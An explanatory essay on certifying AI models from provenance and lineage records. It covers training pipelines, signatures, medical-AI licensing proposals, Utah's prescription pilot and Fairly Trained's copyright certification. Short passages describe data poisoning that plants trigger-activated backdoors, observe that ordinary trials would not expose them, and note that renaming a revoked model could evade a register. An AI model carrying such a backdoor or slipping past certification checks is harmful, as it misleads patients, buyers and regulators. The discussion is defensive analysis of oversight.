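# Provenance and Lineage Records for Training Data and Models as a Basis for Certification

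## What lineage records contain and what a certificate could claim from them

A lineage record is a document or machine-readable file that describes which data, code and earlier models went into an AI model and what its developers did with them. Developers keep these records for themselves, to repeat a result or trace a fault. Certification would also use them to support a certificate, which is a statement by a body other than the developer that a named model, or the process behind it, meets a stated requirement. The issuer can later withdraw the certificate, which is called revocation. Certificates held by people, such as licences and diplomas, are usually called credentials.

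A certifier would want lineage records because nobody can determine a model's history by inspecting the finished model. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and determine how it responds to text. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a Coalition for Secure AI paper with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, IBM and other companies, explains that buyers usually cannot see the training data or the production pipeline, which makes tampering hard to detect and compliance hard to check. How much a record would help depends on what the certificate claims and who vouches for the record.

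### Making a language model, and the record each step could leave

Many developers release only a model's finished weights. The Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything for its Olmo 3 family, so it is a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence of steps that produced the models.

Building a model starts with collecting and filtering text. The Olmo team cleaned and deduplicated a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then drew a training mix of about 6 trillion from it, deliberately repeating some of the better material. A list of the pool's sources therefore doesn't show which documents the model was trained on, or how often.

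In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. For the larger Olmo model, with 32 billion weights, the main run took about 9.5 days on 512 processors and another 35 days on 1,024. Two shorter stages followed, one on text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the other on long documents. During training, the program saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. The team ran the first short stage twice in parallel and then merged the results, so the model's lineage is a graph with a fork and a join. The result is a base model, which people use as a starting point for other models.

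Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The Olmo team did this in three rounds, using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems where the model receives a reward for a good attempt. The team ran each round several times with different settings.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is not clearly separate from fine-tuning. For example, part of Olmo's fine-tuning data consists of reasoning traces written by a model. Whichever model wrote them is a kind of ancestor of Olmo, even though Olmo contains none of its weights, and a record that lists only parent weights would omit it.

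The last route is compression, such as quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. A derived model is one made from a base model by any of these routes or by merging.

| Step | What goes in | Record it could leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting and filtering | Crawled pages, papers, code, licensed collections | Sources with dates and terms of use; filtering scripts; the final mix |
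| Pretraining | The mix, training code | Settings, logs, checkpoints, order of the data |
| Fine-tuning | A base model, smaller datasets | Exact version of the base model; the datasets; which of several runs the developer kept |
| Distillation | A teacher's outputs | Name and version of the teacher; the prompts and outputs |
| Compression | A finished model | Method and settings; versions before and after; repeated tests |

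Some developers keep an AI bill of materials, a structured inventory of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. Even a complete inventory can omit the order of events.

Often no single organisation holds the whole record. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on the later stages of training, lists the checkpoints it used, including the chain behind a model called Zephyr-7B-β. The chain starts with a base model from the company Mistral, followed by two models that a team at the company Hugging Face published under its own name. That team could document every step and setting of its own work and still know no more about the base model's training data than Mistral chose to disclose.

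### Provenance, lineage and the PROV scheme

Writers on the subject use "provenance" and "lineage" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) draw a useful distinction in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Lineage is the chain of inputs and transformations that led from source data to a given model. Provenance includes lineage and adds the material's origin, ownership, custody and associated rights. For a model trained on data from a web crawl, lineage covers which addresses the crawler visited, while provenance also covers whether the developer had any right to the content.

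The difference between lineage and provenance can be expensive. Darapaneni and colleagues recount *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a US judge held in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but downloading pirated copies to build a library was not. The parties settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion. A bought copy and a pirated copy of the same novel may contain identical text and would have the same place in the lineage, so only their provenance would distinguish them.

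The standard vocabulary for such records is *PROV-DM* (2013), a recommendation from W3C, the web standards body. It builds every record from entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) illustrates the scheme with a newspaper chart about crime. A blogger suspects an error in the chart and looks up its record. One activity used two entities, a government dataset and a list of regions, and generated a third, the data grouped by region. A second activity used the grouped data to generate the chart. Derek carried out both activities on behalf of a company, Chart Generators Inc. The blogger now knows where an error could have entered and whom to ask. The same scheme can describe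 a training run with little change. Datasets and checkpoints are entities, fine-tuning is an activity, and the laboratory is an agent.

In PROV, an activity can use something without the result deriving from it. W3C's example is a painter who mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas. Similarly, the Olmo team's selection step used all 9 trillion tokens in the pool, but a document that the step left out had no part in the mix. PROV doesn't specify when a derivation holds, so whoever writes the record has to decide, and a certifier who relies on the record relies on that decision too.

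### Hashes and signatures

Almost every proposal for trustworthy records uses two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash, a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a public algorithm computes from a file. According to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. Finding two different inputs with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice, according to NIST's *one way hash algorithm* entry. So if an examiner publishes the hash of the model she examined, anyone can check whether their own copy is identical by computing its hash and comparing the two.

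A digital signature ties a file to a signer. The signer creates it from the file's hash and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it matches both the signer and the file. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, this establishes where the file came from, shows that it has not been altered, and prevents the signer from denying having signed it. An attestation is a signed statement that a named step took place on named inputs.

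A developer can sign a false list of training data, and the signature will still pass every check. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges this. Under its approach, the buyer first decides whether to trust the signer, then verifies the signature, and trusts the signer less in future if a claim turns out to be false. The signature protects the statement from undetected changes in transit, but the buyer must rely on the signer's reputation to judge whether it is true. Google (2023) acknowledged a similar limit when it promoted model signing. Signatures would reveal tampering with a model on its way to the user, but they could not establish everything a user might want to know about it.

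### Four things a certificate could claim

Suppose a certifier has a lineage record in hand and must decide what to write on the certificate. Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes claims about integrity (the model has this hash), about provenance (it came from these inputs by this process) and about other properties, such as a test score. Its provenance claims are worth splitting, because inputs and steps can go wrong separately. A developer may use exactly the declared data and skip the declared filtering, or follow the declared recipe on data that include an undeclared source. That gives four claims:

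- Integrity: this file is the one the certifier examined.
- Origin: these were its sources.
- Process: the developer followed these steps.
- Behaviour: the model will act acceptably in use.

An integrity claim is easy to check by comparing two hashes, but it covers only one exact file. Fine-tuning, distillation and quantization each produce a new file with a new hash, so the derived model inherits no integrity claim from its parent. The Coalition for Secure AI wants producers to sign again after each of these steps. Converting a model to another file format also changes the hash, even if the weights stay the same.

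A lineage record is direct evidence of origin and process, but it can be incomplete. Every entry in a list of sources can be correct while one source is missing, so the list cannot show by itself that the developer used nothing else. Yet people often want a certificate that something was not used. For example, Darapaneni and colleagues report that the *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated datasets and to certify that it had trained no deployed model on them.

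A claim about behaviour differs from the other three, which concern what has already happened and which a record of the past can bear on directly. It also covers inputs that nobody has tried yet. Engineers can read the source code of ordinary software and reason about what it will do, but nobody has a method for working out from trillions of training tokens and a training procedure how a language model will answer a given question. The certifier therefore needs an extra premise, such as that models made in the same way from similar data have behaved well before. That inference is reasonable when there are many similar cases, but there are few so far for language models, and the way they are made keeps changing.

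A lineage record can include test results, and the Coalition for Secure AI provides for signed test scores. Ettinger and colleagues report a score of 96.2 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, for their best 32-billion-weight model. A signature on that figure would establish who reported it and for which weights, but whether the model will solve the next problem would remain an inference. Lineage affects how sound that inference is, because a high score means little if the test questions were in the training data. The Olmo team cites research in which such leaks made worthless reward signals in training look as effective as correct ones. For its own experiments on the question, the team removed overlaps between its reinforcement-learning data and the earlier training data. An outsider can check for such leaks only with access to the data.

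Lineage is probably more useful for casting doubt on a model than for clearing one. Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves or performs worse. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. If a source turns out to contain poisoned material, a certifier could use lineage records to find the models that used it and revoke or re-examine their certificates. If no source is known to be bad, the certifier can conclude much less, because an attacker is unlikely to have labelled the poisoned material.

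A model's performance can also decline after it is examined, even though its file and hash stay the same. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out that a system's accuracy may fall after release, with no visible failure, because its inputs have changed. They conclude that trust in such a system cannot rest only on checks before deployment.

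### Who vouches for the record

The same claim can rest on evidence of very different strength. The weakest is the developer's own declaration. Most public documentation of models is of this kind, including the "model cards" and "system cards" that companies publish with their releases. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Blueprints of Trust* that people write these cards by hand and that the cards follow no common format. They also report that more than half of the repositories on Hugging Face have incomplete documentation. A declaration has some value as evidence, because a company that lies in public takes a legal and commercial risk, but a certifier who merely repeats it adds no further evidence.

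A signed attestation is stronger, and how much stronger depends on who holds the key. SLSA, a specification for describing how people produce software, sets out increasing levels of protection in its *Build* track. The first level requires only a record, which can be unsigned and which SLSA calls "trivial to bypass or forge". At the next level, the platform that builds the software generates and signs the record. Forgery then takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy but still deters people who could lose their jobs or be sued. At the top level, the platform also prevents separate runs from influencing one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the steps that the user controls. The scheme transfers imperfectly to AI because a large developer may own the cluster on which it trains, so a company with a reason to falsify the record could also control the platform that signs it.

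The strongest evidence is a check by an outsider. In cryptographers' terms, the developer who makes a claim about training is the prover, and the outsider who tests it is the verifier. Checking integrity takes almost no effort, because anyone can recompute a hash. The obvious way to check origin and process is to repeat the training, which is rarely practical. Ettinger and colleagues report that training and evaluating their original 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading commercial models, and few developers publish the data needed to repeat their training. A verifier will usually have to settle for spot checks or tests on the finished weights.

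In practice, signing is most advanced for the easiest claim, that a model's files have not changed since they were signed. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. In September 2025, the coalition still described signed provenance as a feature for future releases of the main open-source signing tool. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from Sigstore, the project that supplies much of the underlying technology, also called trusted provenance for machine learning a future step. OpenSSF, the open-source security group behind the signature format, listed training data sources among the details it had yet to incorporate. The research literature is not far ahead. Many of the mechanisms that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed were designs or prototypes, and few studies had tested them under realistic working conditions. A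 buyer may therefore receive a model with a valid signature on its files and an account of the training data that nobody outside the company has examined.

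## Proposals to license medical AI as clinicians are licensed

Doctors' credentials rest partly on a record of their training. An American doctor needs a degree from an accredited school, passes in national examinations and a period of supervised work. Several authors have proposed licensing medical AI similarly. Such a licence would certify a model, although its supporters borrow their vocabulary from credentials for people. All of the proposals would require testing the model and supervising its use, but most leave out what the model learned from, which lineage records would document.

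### Accrediting the data

In *Dr. AI, Where did you get your degree?* (2018), Raff, Lantzy and Maier of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton proposed regulating medical AI that keeps learning after its release more like a doctor than like a device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats AI products as medical devices, and its reviews suit products that stay the same. Raff and colleagues would instead accredit the way developers collect and prepare training data, as medical schools are accredited, and then judge the software by patient outcomes.

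An accreditor would consider the data and its intended tasks together. At a minimum, the patients should vary in characteristics such as age and weight. Scans should come from machines of different makes and versions and resemble those the software will process in the clinic. The metadata should be complete. The developer should also train the software to predict something measurable and clinically important, such as an insulin level, rather than whatever is available in the insurance claims.

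Their best evidence comes from the 2016 Data Science Bowl, a competition on heart function that Booz Allen Hamilton organised. The organisers had recorded which hospital labelled the MRI scans, and found that this strongly predicted one of the heart measurements, although it had no diagnostic value. A model could have exploited the pattern and scored well without learning much about hearts. The organisers noticed only because they had kept the record. This is a single anecdote, but a lineage record can reveal this kind of fault, while a test on more scans from the same hospitals would miss it.

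After release, review boards of outside and internal experts would oversee the software. They could require updates based on new medical standards (the counterpart of continuing education), penalise the producer for errors, and take a harmful product off the market. The software would gain autonomy gradually, as an intern does, and its developer might have to carry a form of malpractice insurance. Raff and colleagues would keep clinical trials. They oppose requiring the model to be interpretable, because regulators of medical products traditionally consider whether a product is safe and effective far more than how it works.

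Raff and colleagues name no accreditor and set no thresholds. Their scheme best fits a model trained on a modest collection of scans and is much harder to apply to a language model. Nobody could check whether the patients are representative in a pool of 9 trillion tokens, like the one behind Olmo 3, and most of that text isn't about patients. An accreditor could perhaps approve the filtering procedure and the smaller medical datasets used in fine-tuning.

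### Examinations, supervised practice and discipline

A later proposal, *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025), concerns language models. It points out that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks, while a generative model can serve many purposes. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, summarises the article in *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* and adds that nobody is clearly accountable to a regulator when one company builds the underlying model, another fine-tunes it and others extend it with plug-ins.

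The proposal's main content is a table of parallels, given here in condensed form:

| Part of licensing | Clinician | Generative AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the licence | Accredited degree; national board examinations; supervised clinical training | Technical validation of set competencies ("AI national board examinations"); supervised pilot in accredited "implementation centers" |
| Scope of practice | Approved services, patient groups and degree of autonomy | Approved functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy |
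| Local permission | Health systems grant privileges, review outcomes and can suspend | Health systems' AI committees approve local use, monitor quality and can deactivate the model |
| Continuing oversight | Continuing education and periodic assessments | Yearly rerun of updated benchmarks; reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | Fines, suspension, revocation or retraining; entry in a national data bank | Probation, patches, extra guardrails, suspension or revocation; public database of disciplined models |
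| Liability | Manufacturers, health systems and clinicians | Supervising clinician and institution for restricted or riskier uses; developer as autonomy grows |

In the first row, the clinician must meet three requirements and the model two. The board examinations correspond to technical validation and supervised training corresponds to the pilot, but nothing corresponds to the degree. On the model's side, "accredited" describes the health systems that would host the pilot, where a finished model starts work. The other rows all concern what the model does in use. A medical board can order a clinician to retrain, whereas the digital board would ask for patches or guardrails.

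A technical validation could include a review of the training data, but the comparison with board examinations suggests that Bressman and colleagues mean a test of performance. They may have had practical reasons, since a general-purpose model has no curriculum that a medical accreditor would recognise and its developer may regard the data as a trade secret. Still, the table omits the element of a medical licence that Raff and colleagues put first.

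A proposal by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard has the same gap, at least as Craven (2026) reports it in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*. They would have a model take clinicians' certification exams, work under expert supervision as a resident does, and be retrained and recertified over time. They prefer this to device review because nobody could evaluate every possible interaction before release. They describe the result as an oversight mechanism, not a regulatory scheme, and leave open whether the FDA or a new public-private board would run it. Google develops models of this kind, so it has an interest in how they are overseen.

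Chevon Rariy, who sits on an FDA advisory committee on digital health, welcomed the idea but told Craven that overworked clinicians cannot realistically audit every output. She also wanted any framework to address gaps and biases in past medical research, which poorly designed AI could amplify. An examination can reveal some of those gaps, but only for the patients and conditions it covers.

### Licensing the company instead

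Some critics would not license a model at all. *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, from CLEAR, an association of professional regulators, summarises an opinion piece that would place the duties on the organisations that develop and deploy the AI. These organisations would have to test its accuracy, disclose its limits, provide human oversight, keep records and answer for foreseeable harm. This approach is attractive because a company can pay damages and obey an order.

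The Cicero Institute, a US think tank, has drafted a bill for state legislatures, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), that combines the two ideas. A company would hold the licence and its AI would perform the clinical work. The first licence would normally be provisional for two years, and the state would convert it to a full one if the service performed at least as well as human clinicians. An applicant must show malpractice insurance, post a bond of at least $50,000, and submit its larger owners to criminal background checks. The bill doesn't list an account of the training data among these requirements, yet a later clause limits the company to acts consistent with the model's training data "as submitted" to the state.

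The bill also lets a company get a temporary licence without a review if the state misses its deadline, normally 90 days, and the company swears that it meets the minimum requirements.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which was still a bill before Congress in April 2026, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. According to MedPage Today (2026), a system would need authorisation from the state concerned and approval from the FDA.

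### Utah's pilot

Utah has gone further in practice, though without licensing a model. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to set aside a state rule for a named company for a limited time. The office did this for Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, and a licensed physician's name goes on every refill. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* state that an agreement is neither an endorsement nor a licence to practise.

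The pilot resembles a residency. In the first phase a physician approves each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, in the second a physician reviews it soon afterwards, and in the third physicians check a random sample. The office originally let the software advance after 250 prescriptions in total. It now requires 250 in each group of medications, and the office must then approve the advance.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal.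 The office later removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. The software passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, who found the caution excessive in about three out of ten. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that, before the pilot, Doctronic had told regulators its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The company did that review itself, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. The 99.2% figure therefore doesn't conflict with the 91% agreement in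 the pilot, but it would have been a poor guide to it.

Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026, and the office must decide on any extension. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more clinical pilots that the office announced on 5 October. Nolla Health's pilot goes beyond renewals by letting software prescribe acne creams and gels. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 afterwards, then checks at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objected that AI practising on its own should have to meet the high standards set for people, and doubted that it could.

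Utah's approach relies almost entirely on observing the product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks applicants for a working demonstration, test cases, insurance documents and a long proposal that covers the development process. The document does not mention training data, although the office also scores proposals against a separate, more detailed rubric.

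### How far the comparison with people holds

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) compares people with AI agents, meaning models that act through software tools, and concludes that an identity system designed for people cannot be extended to agents. Several of the differences it lists also matter for licensing, though not all of them make a model harder to certify.

A doctor's licence covers one person, while a company can run thousands of exact copies of a model. A test of one copy is therefore evidence about all the others, and anyone with access to the files can compare their hashes to confirm that two copies are identical. But the copies also share their faults. A doctor who misunderstands a drug interaction endangers her own patients, whereas a model with the same gap could repeat the error wherever it is used. A licence would also have to specify the model's instructions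 and tools, because identical weights can behave differently when these change.

Anyone can fine-tune a copy of a model whose weights are public and offer the result under a similar name, whereas nobody can retrain a surgeon without her knowledge. Even when the weights are secret, the company that holds the licence may have rented the underlying model from a supplier and know very little about its history.

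That supplier can also replace the model overnight. In commentary on the Utah pilot quoted by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that once a health system has adopted a tool, the vendor may change it significantly without the same scrutiny. Bressman and colleagues propose a yearly retest. A periodic check suits clinicians, whose knowledge goes out of date slowly, but a model may change the day after its test and then stay the same for months. It would be better to require a new test after every material change, and the board would need a record of changes to know when one is due.

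The Cicero Institute bill would require companies to keep an unalterable copy of the weights, decision logic and instructions for each version in use for two years, so that an auditor could replay a particular patient's case. However, it exempts components that the company cannot access, and it gives general-purpose language models from outside suppliers as an example. In many products, this would exempt the part that does most of the clinical reasoning.

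A model's training is much easier to document than a person's. A medical school can list the courses a student took, but not what else she read or how much of it she absorbed. A developer can log every document and setting used in training, and someone with the data, the code and enough money can repeat at least part of the run. A degree is a crude summary of an education, used because nothing better is available. Developers can provide a better record of a model's training, yet most licensing proposals require less information than a degree provides. Certification of health software already requires some development records, so medicine has a precedent for this approach.

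Medical boards have seen many thousands of graduates from similar schools and know roughly what to expect of the next one. Boards that license models might have to collect lineage records for years before they could say which kinds of training tend to produce good clinical models.

The comparison with clinicians is weakest on liability. The threat of losing a licence works on a doctor because she has a livelihood and a reputation to protect. A model has neither, and no legal standing, so the penalties have to fall on people and companies. Bressman and colleagues would move liability from the supervising clinician to the developer as autonomy increases. Utah requires each company to carry malpractice insurance or insure itself.

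Revoking a licence would be harder to enforce against a model than against a doctor, who remains the same person under a new name. A developer whose model lost its licence could fine-tune it slightly, rename it and apply again. The new version would have a different hash, so the board would not find it in a public database that listed disciplined models only by name and hash. The board would need to know which model the new one came from.

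### Examination questions in the training data

An examiner uses a candidate's answers to a few hundred questions to infer how she would do on thousands of others. The inference fails if she has seen the questions in advance. Medical examiners deal with this by keeping questions secret, and a candidate can memorise only a limited amount. But a language model may have trained, without anyone intending to cheat, on a large part of the public web, including past questions, revision guides and forum posts in which candidates recall what they were asked.

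A little arithmetic shows how badly this can distort a result. Suppose that a share *L* of the questions was in the training data and that the model gets all of those right. On unfamiliar questions it is right with probability *p*. Its expected score *S* is then

*S* = *L* + (1 − *L*)*p*, so that *p* = (*S* − *L*) / (1 − *L*).

A model that scores 90% and answers every leaked question correctly would get 90% of new questions right if no exam questions had leaked, 80% if half had, and only 50% if four-fifths had. Real models don't fit this calculation exactly, since a model may fail to remember a question it saw once, or may learn something general from it. But the examiner can't work out from the score alone which case applies. She also needs *L*, the fraction of questions that leaked, which depends on the training data.

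A list of sources would give her only a rough idea of *L*. To estimate it properly, she or someone she trusts would have to search the data for the questions, including translations and close paraphrases. If the model was distilled from a teacher whose training data included the questions, the teacher may have passed on the answers in a different form, and a search of the student's own data could miss them. The examiner would have to follow the lineage back to the teacher.

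Writing new questions for each examination is the obvious remedy, and the "updated benchmarks" in Bressman and colleagues' table may be meant to provide it. New questions help a great deal, but the examiner still needs records showing that training ended before she wrote them and that the developer did no further training afterwards. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may also have a copy of the questions once the model has answered them, so the examiner can't safely treat them as new the following year.

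Keeping the test scans secret also doesn't solve the problem that the Data Science Bowl's organisers found. If the test scans came from the same hospitals as the training scans, a model that had learned to recognise the hospital would still do well, even if no developer had ever seen those scans. A fair test has to differ from the training data in the right ways, and an examiner who knows nothing about that data can't tell whether her test does.

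### Performance and history

Arguably, none of this matters much once a model is in use. Most patients choosing a surgeon would rather see the results of her last 500 operations than her university transcript, and it seems reasonable to judge a model the same way. The Cicero Institute's bill directs regulators to focus on outcomes and safety instead of technical methods. Raff and colleagues also want outcomes to decide whether a product stays on the market. Judging a model by its results with real patients largely avoids the problem of leaked questions, because new cases were not in its training data.

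The reply is right about ordinary competence. Utah's office could learn more about whether Doctronic's software renews prescriptions sensibly from a few thousand reviewed renewals than from a complete list of the software's training sources. The office also expects companies to report how often the AI disagrees with a reviewer compared with how often human reviewers disagree with each other. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, and lineage records could not provide the comparison.

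Observation is much less effective at detecting rare errors than common ones. If physicians reviewed 250 renewals in a medication group and found no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. A larger trial would lower that limit but would do little to expose a backdoor, because ordinary patients would be unlikely to enter the input that triggers it.

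A track record also has to belong to the surgeon or model that will do the work. A surgeon's past results carry over to her next operation without argument because the same person performs both. Results from one version of a model carry over to the next only to the extent that the two are alike, so a developer who wants credit for the earlier version's record has to show what changed between them.

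## Fairly Trained: a certificate based on the sources of training data

Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies generative AI, asks where the training data came from and whether the developer had permission to use it. It doesn't test the model, while most proposals for licensing medical AI take the opposite approach.

Ed Newton-Rex, a computer scientist, launched Fairly Trained in January 2024, two months after resigning from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Ed Newton-Rex launches certification for AI models respect copyrights*, he had led work there on a music generator trained on licensed recordings, but could not change the company's prevailing view of fair use. Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission, and many AI companies rely on it to train on copyrighted work.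 Fairly Trained argued at its launch that many buyers would prefer companies that ask for consent but had no easy way to identify them. Practices can also differ within a company, and Newton-Rex gave the example of one that seeks licences for its audio model while another team trains a language model without them.

### What a certified model may learn from

Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires every item of training data to belong to one of four categories:

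- material supplied for training under a contract with someone entitled to grant the rights
- material under an open licence that suits the use
- material in the public domain worldwide
- material that the developer fully owns

There is no allowance for small amounts of anything else, and the scheme refuses models that rely on fair use or a similar exception.

The same conditions apply to any third-party or open model that the developer uses, and to any model that generated synthetic training data. Taken literally, this rule covers the whole lineage, because a teacher model's own teachers would also have to meet the conditions. Even if the Allen Institute had licensed every web page in Olmo 3's training data, it would still have to show that the model that wrote some of the reasoning traces in that data met the conditions.

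Applicants also need a "robust process" for checking that their suppliers hold the necessary rights, and another for recording which data they used in each training run. The requirements don't define "robust" or prescribe a format for the records.

The four categories involve consent to very different degrees, although Fairly Trained describes the scheme as being about consent. Nobody has to agree to the use of a public-domain novel. A photographer who chose an open licence fifteen years ago agreed to reuse by strangers, but probably without thinking of AI. The licence labels on public datasets are also sometimes wrong. Under the first category, a record label or stock-image library can consent on behalf of the people whose work it handles. CMU (2024), a music-industry news service, noted that artists and songwriters want labels and publishers to obtain each creator's agreement first. Fairly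 Trained acknowledges this disagreement and doesn't claim to settle it. It argues that once an AI company has to ask permission, rights holders can also negotiate for payment and credit.

### From submission to decision

A company fills in a short online form, then sends a written submission and pays a fee of $150 to $500, depending on its revenue. According to Newton-Rex in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, the questions mainly concern what the training data is and which internal procedures ensure that employees use nothing else. The procedures matter because a list of sources can't show that it is complete. Fairly Trained reviews the answers, sometimes asks for more information, and grants the certificate once it is satisfied about the data, the procedures and the licences. The company then pays an annual fee of $500 to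 $6,000.

It is unclear who reads the submissions. Fairly Trained's website names four advisers without giving them a role in decisions. One, Tom Gruber, is a co-founder of LifeScore, which was among the first nine companies to receive a certificate. Another, Maria Pallante, heads the Association of American Publishers, whose members stand to gain if AI companies buy licences. Nothing suggests that either influenced a decision, but an outsider can't rule it out.

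Newton-Rex told Scientific American that his organisation did not inspect applicants' systems and that "a lot of this is trust-based right now." A careful reviewer could still notice a source that needs a licence the applicant doesn't have, or a third-party model known to have been trained on scraped text, but would have no way to notice a dataset that the applicant had left out.

KL3M, the first language model to pass, gives some idea of what an applicant has to establish. 273 Ventures, a legal-technology start-up led by Michael Bommarito and the law professor Daniel Martin Katz, made the model. According to VentureBeat's *The first Fairly Trained AI large language model is here* (2024), they spent much of the company's early months working out which documents they could use without risking infringement. Their sources included US government documents and old legal filings. Whether they could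 use a document depended partly on its country of origin. British government bodies, for example, can claim Crown Copyright, so a British report might be off limits even though its American equivalent was free to use.

The work on KL3M's data included a manual review of 10,000 documents. Even if these averaged a generous 10,000 tokens each, they made up only about 0.03% of the training dataset, which had about 350 billion tokens. At this scale, a developer can approve sources but can't read everything in them, and an apparently safe source may contain other people's work. For instance, a court filing may include a copyrighted report as an exhibit.

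### Several models in one product

Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* explains why the scheme introduced a separate badge in August 2024 for companies that had certified only part of a product. An image generator may consist of three models: a text encoder that turns the user's prompt into numbers, a U-Net that uses those numbers to produce a compressed image, and an autoencoder that converts the result into a full picture. The three often have different training data, and some may come from another company.

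Suppose a company trains its U-Net on licensed photographs but uses a text encoder that someone else trained on scraped captions. The whole product would fail certification, because third-party models have to meet the same conditions. The company could apply to certify the U-Net alone. If it succeeded, it would receive the new badge and have to tell users which parts of the product were certified. The first two companies to receive this badge were Jen, for the audio models in its music generator, and Kits AI, for its voice and instrument models.

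The disclosure rule is sensible, since most users would assume that a badge covers the whole product, but it doesn't address how one part influences another. A U-Net learns to produce images from the encoder's output, so an encoder trained on scraped text influences even a U-Net trained only on licensed photographs. Fairly Trained excludes synthetic data generated by models that don't meet its conditions, and the same reasoning would seem to exclude such an encoder. The August 2024 announcement doesn't cover this.

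### Changes after certification

Fairly Trained re-evaluates each certificate every year. If a company changes its practices between reviews and no longer qualifies, Fairly Trained expects the company to report this and then rescinds the certificate. It can also withdraw a certificate, without a refund, if it learns something that would have changed its decision to certify. Until the next review, it therefore depends on the company to report that it no longer qualifies, or on someone else to find out.

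Fairly Trained's public register lists certified companies and models by name, with a line or two about each, but no dates, version numbers or hashes. Someone who downloads a model can't tell from the register whether it is the one Fairly Trained assessed. A certificate for a whole company also covers models the company hadn't built when it applied.

Another weakness is that readers of the list can't distinguish a lapsed certificate from a revoked one. BRIA AI, the only image company among the first nine certified, was missing from the list in December 2025, and Fairly Trained's blog never mentioned a withdrawal. BRIA may just have stopped paying the fee. It apparently hadn't changed its approach, since PetaPixel's *Ethical AI Image Generator Bria Releases Next-Gen Model* (2025) reported the company's claim that its latest model was trained only on fully licensed data. Readers couldn't check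 that claim either. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no publicly available data sources for a BRIA model from May 2025.

### How many models, and of what kind

Fairly Trained announced nine certified companies in January 2024, five more in March and the two individual certifications in August, sixteen in all. The December 2025 list had thirteen names and did not include Jen or Kits AI, though the site may have listed individual certifications separately. Eleven of the thirteen work in music or sound. The other two are Voicemod, which changes users' voices, and KL3M.

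Music may be easier to certify because a developer can license a large catalogue from one owner or make its own. Frostbite Orckings, a virtual metal band on the list, says its training material is based entirely on input from its team. Language models usually need far more material, from far more owners. In early 2024 Newton-Rex told Scientific American that he knew of no large language model that could qualify. Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* presented KL3M that March as evidence that one could. KL3M is limited evidence, because 273 Ventures built it mainly for legal work and the larger of the two versions available at the time had 1.7 billion weights, compared with 32 billion for the larger Olmo 3 model. None of the leading commercial language models is on the list.

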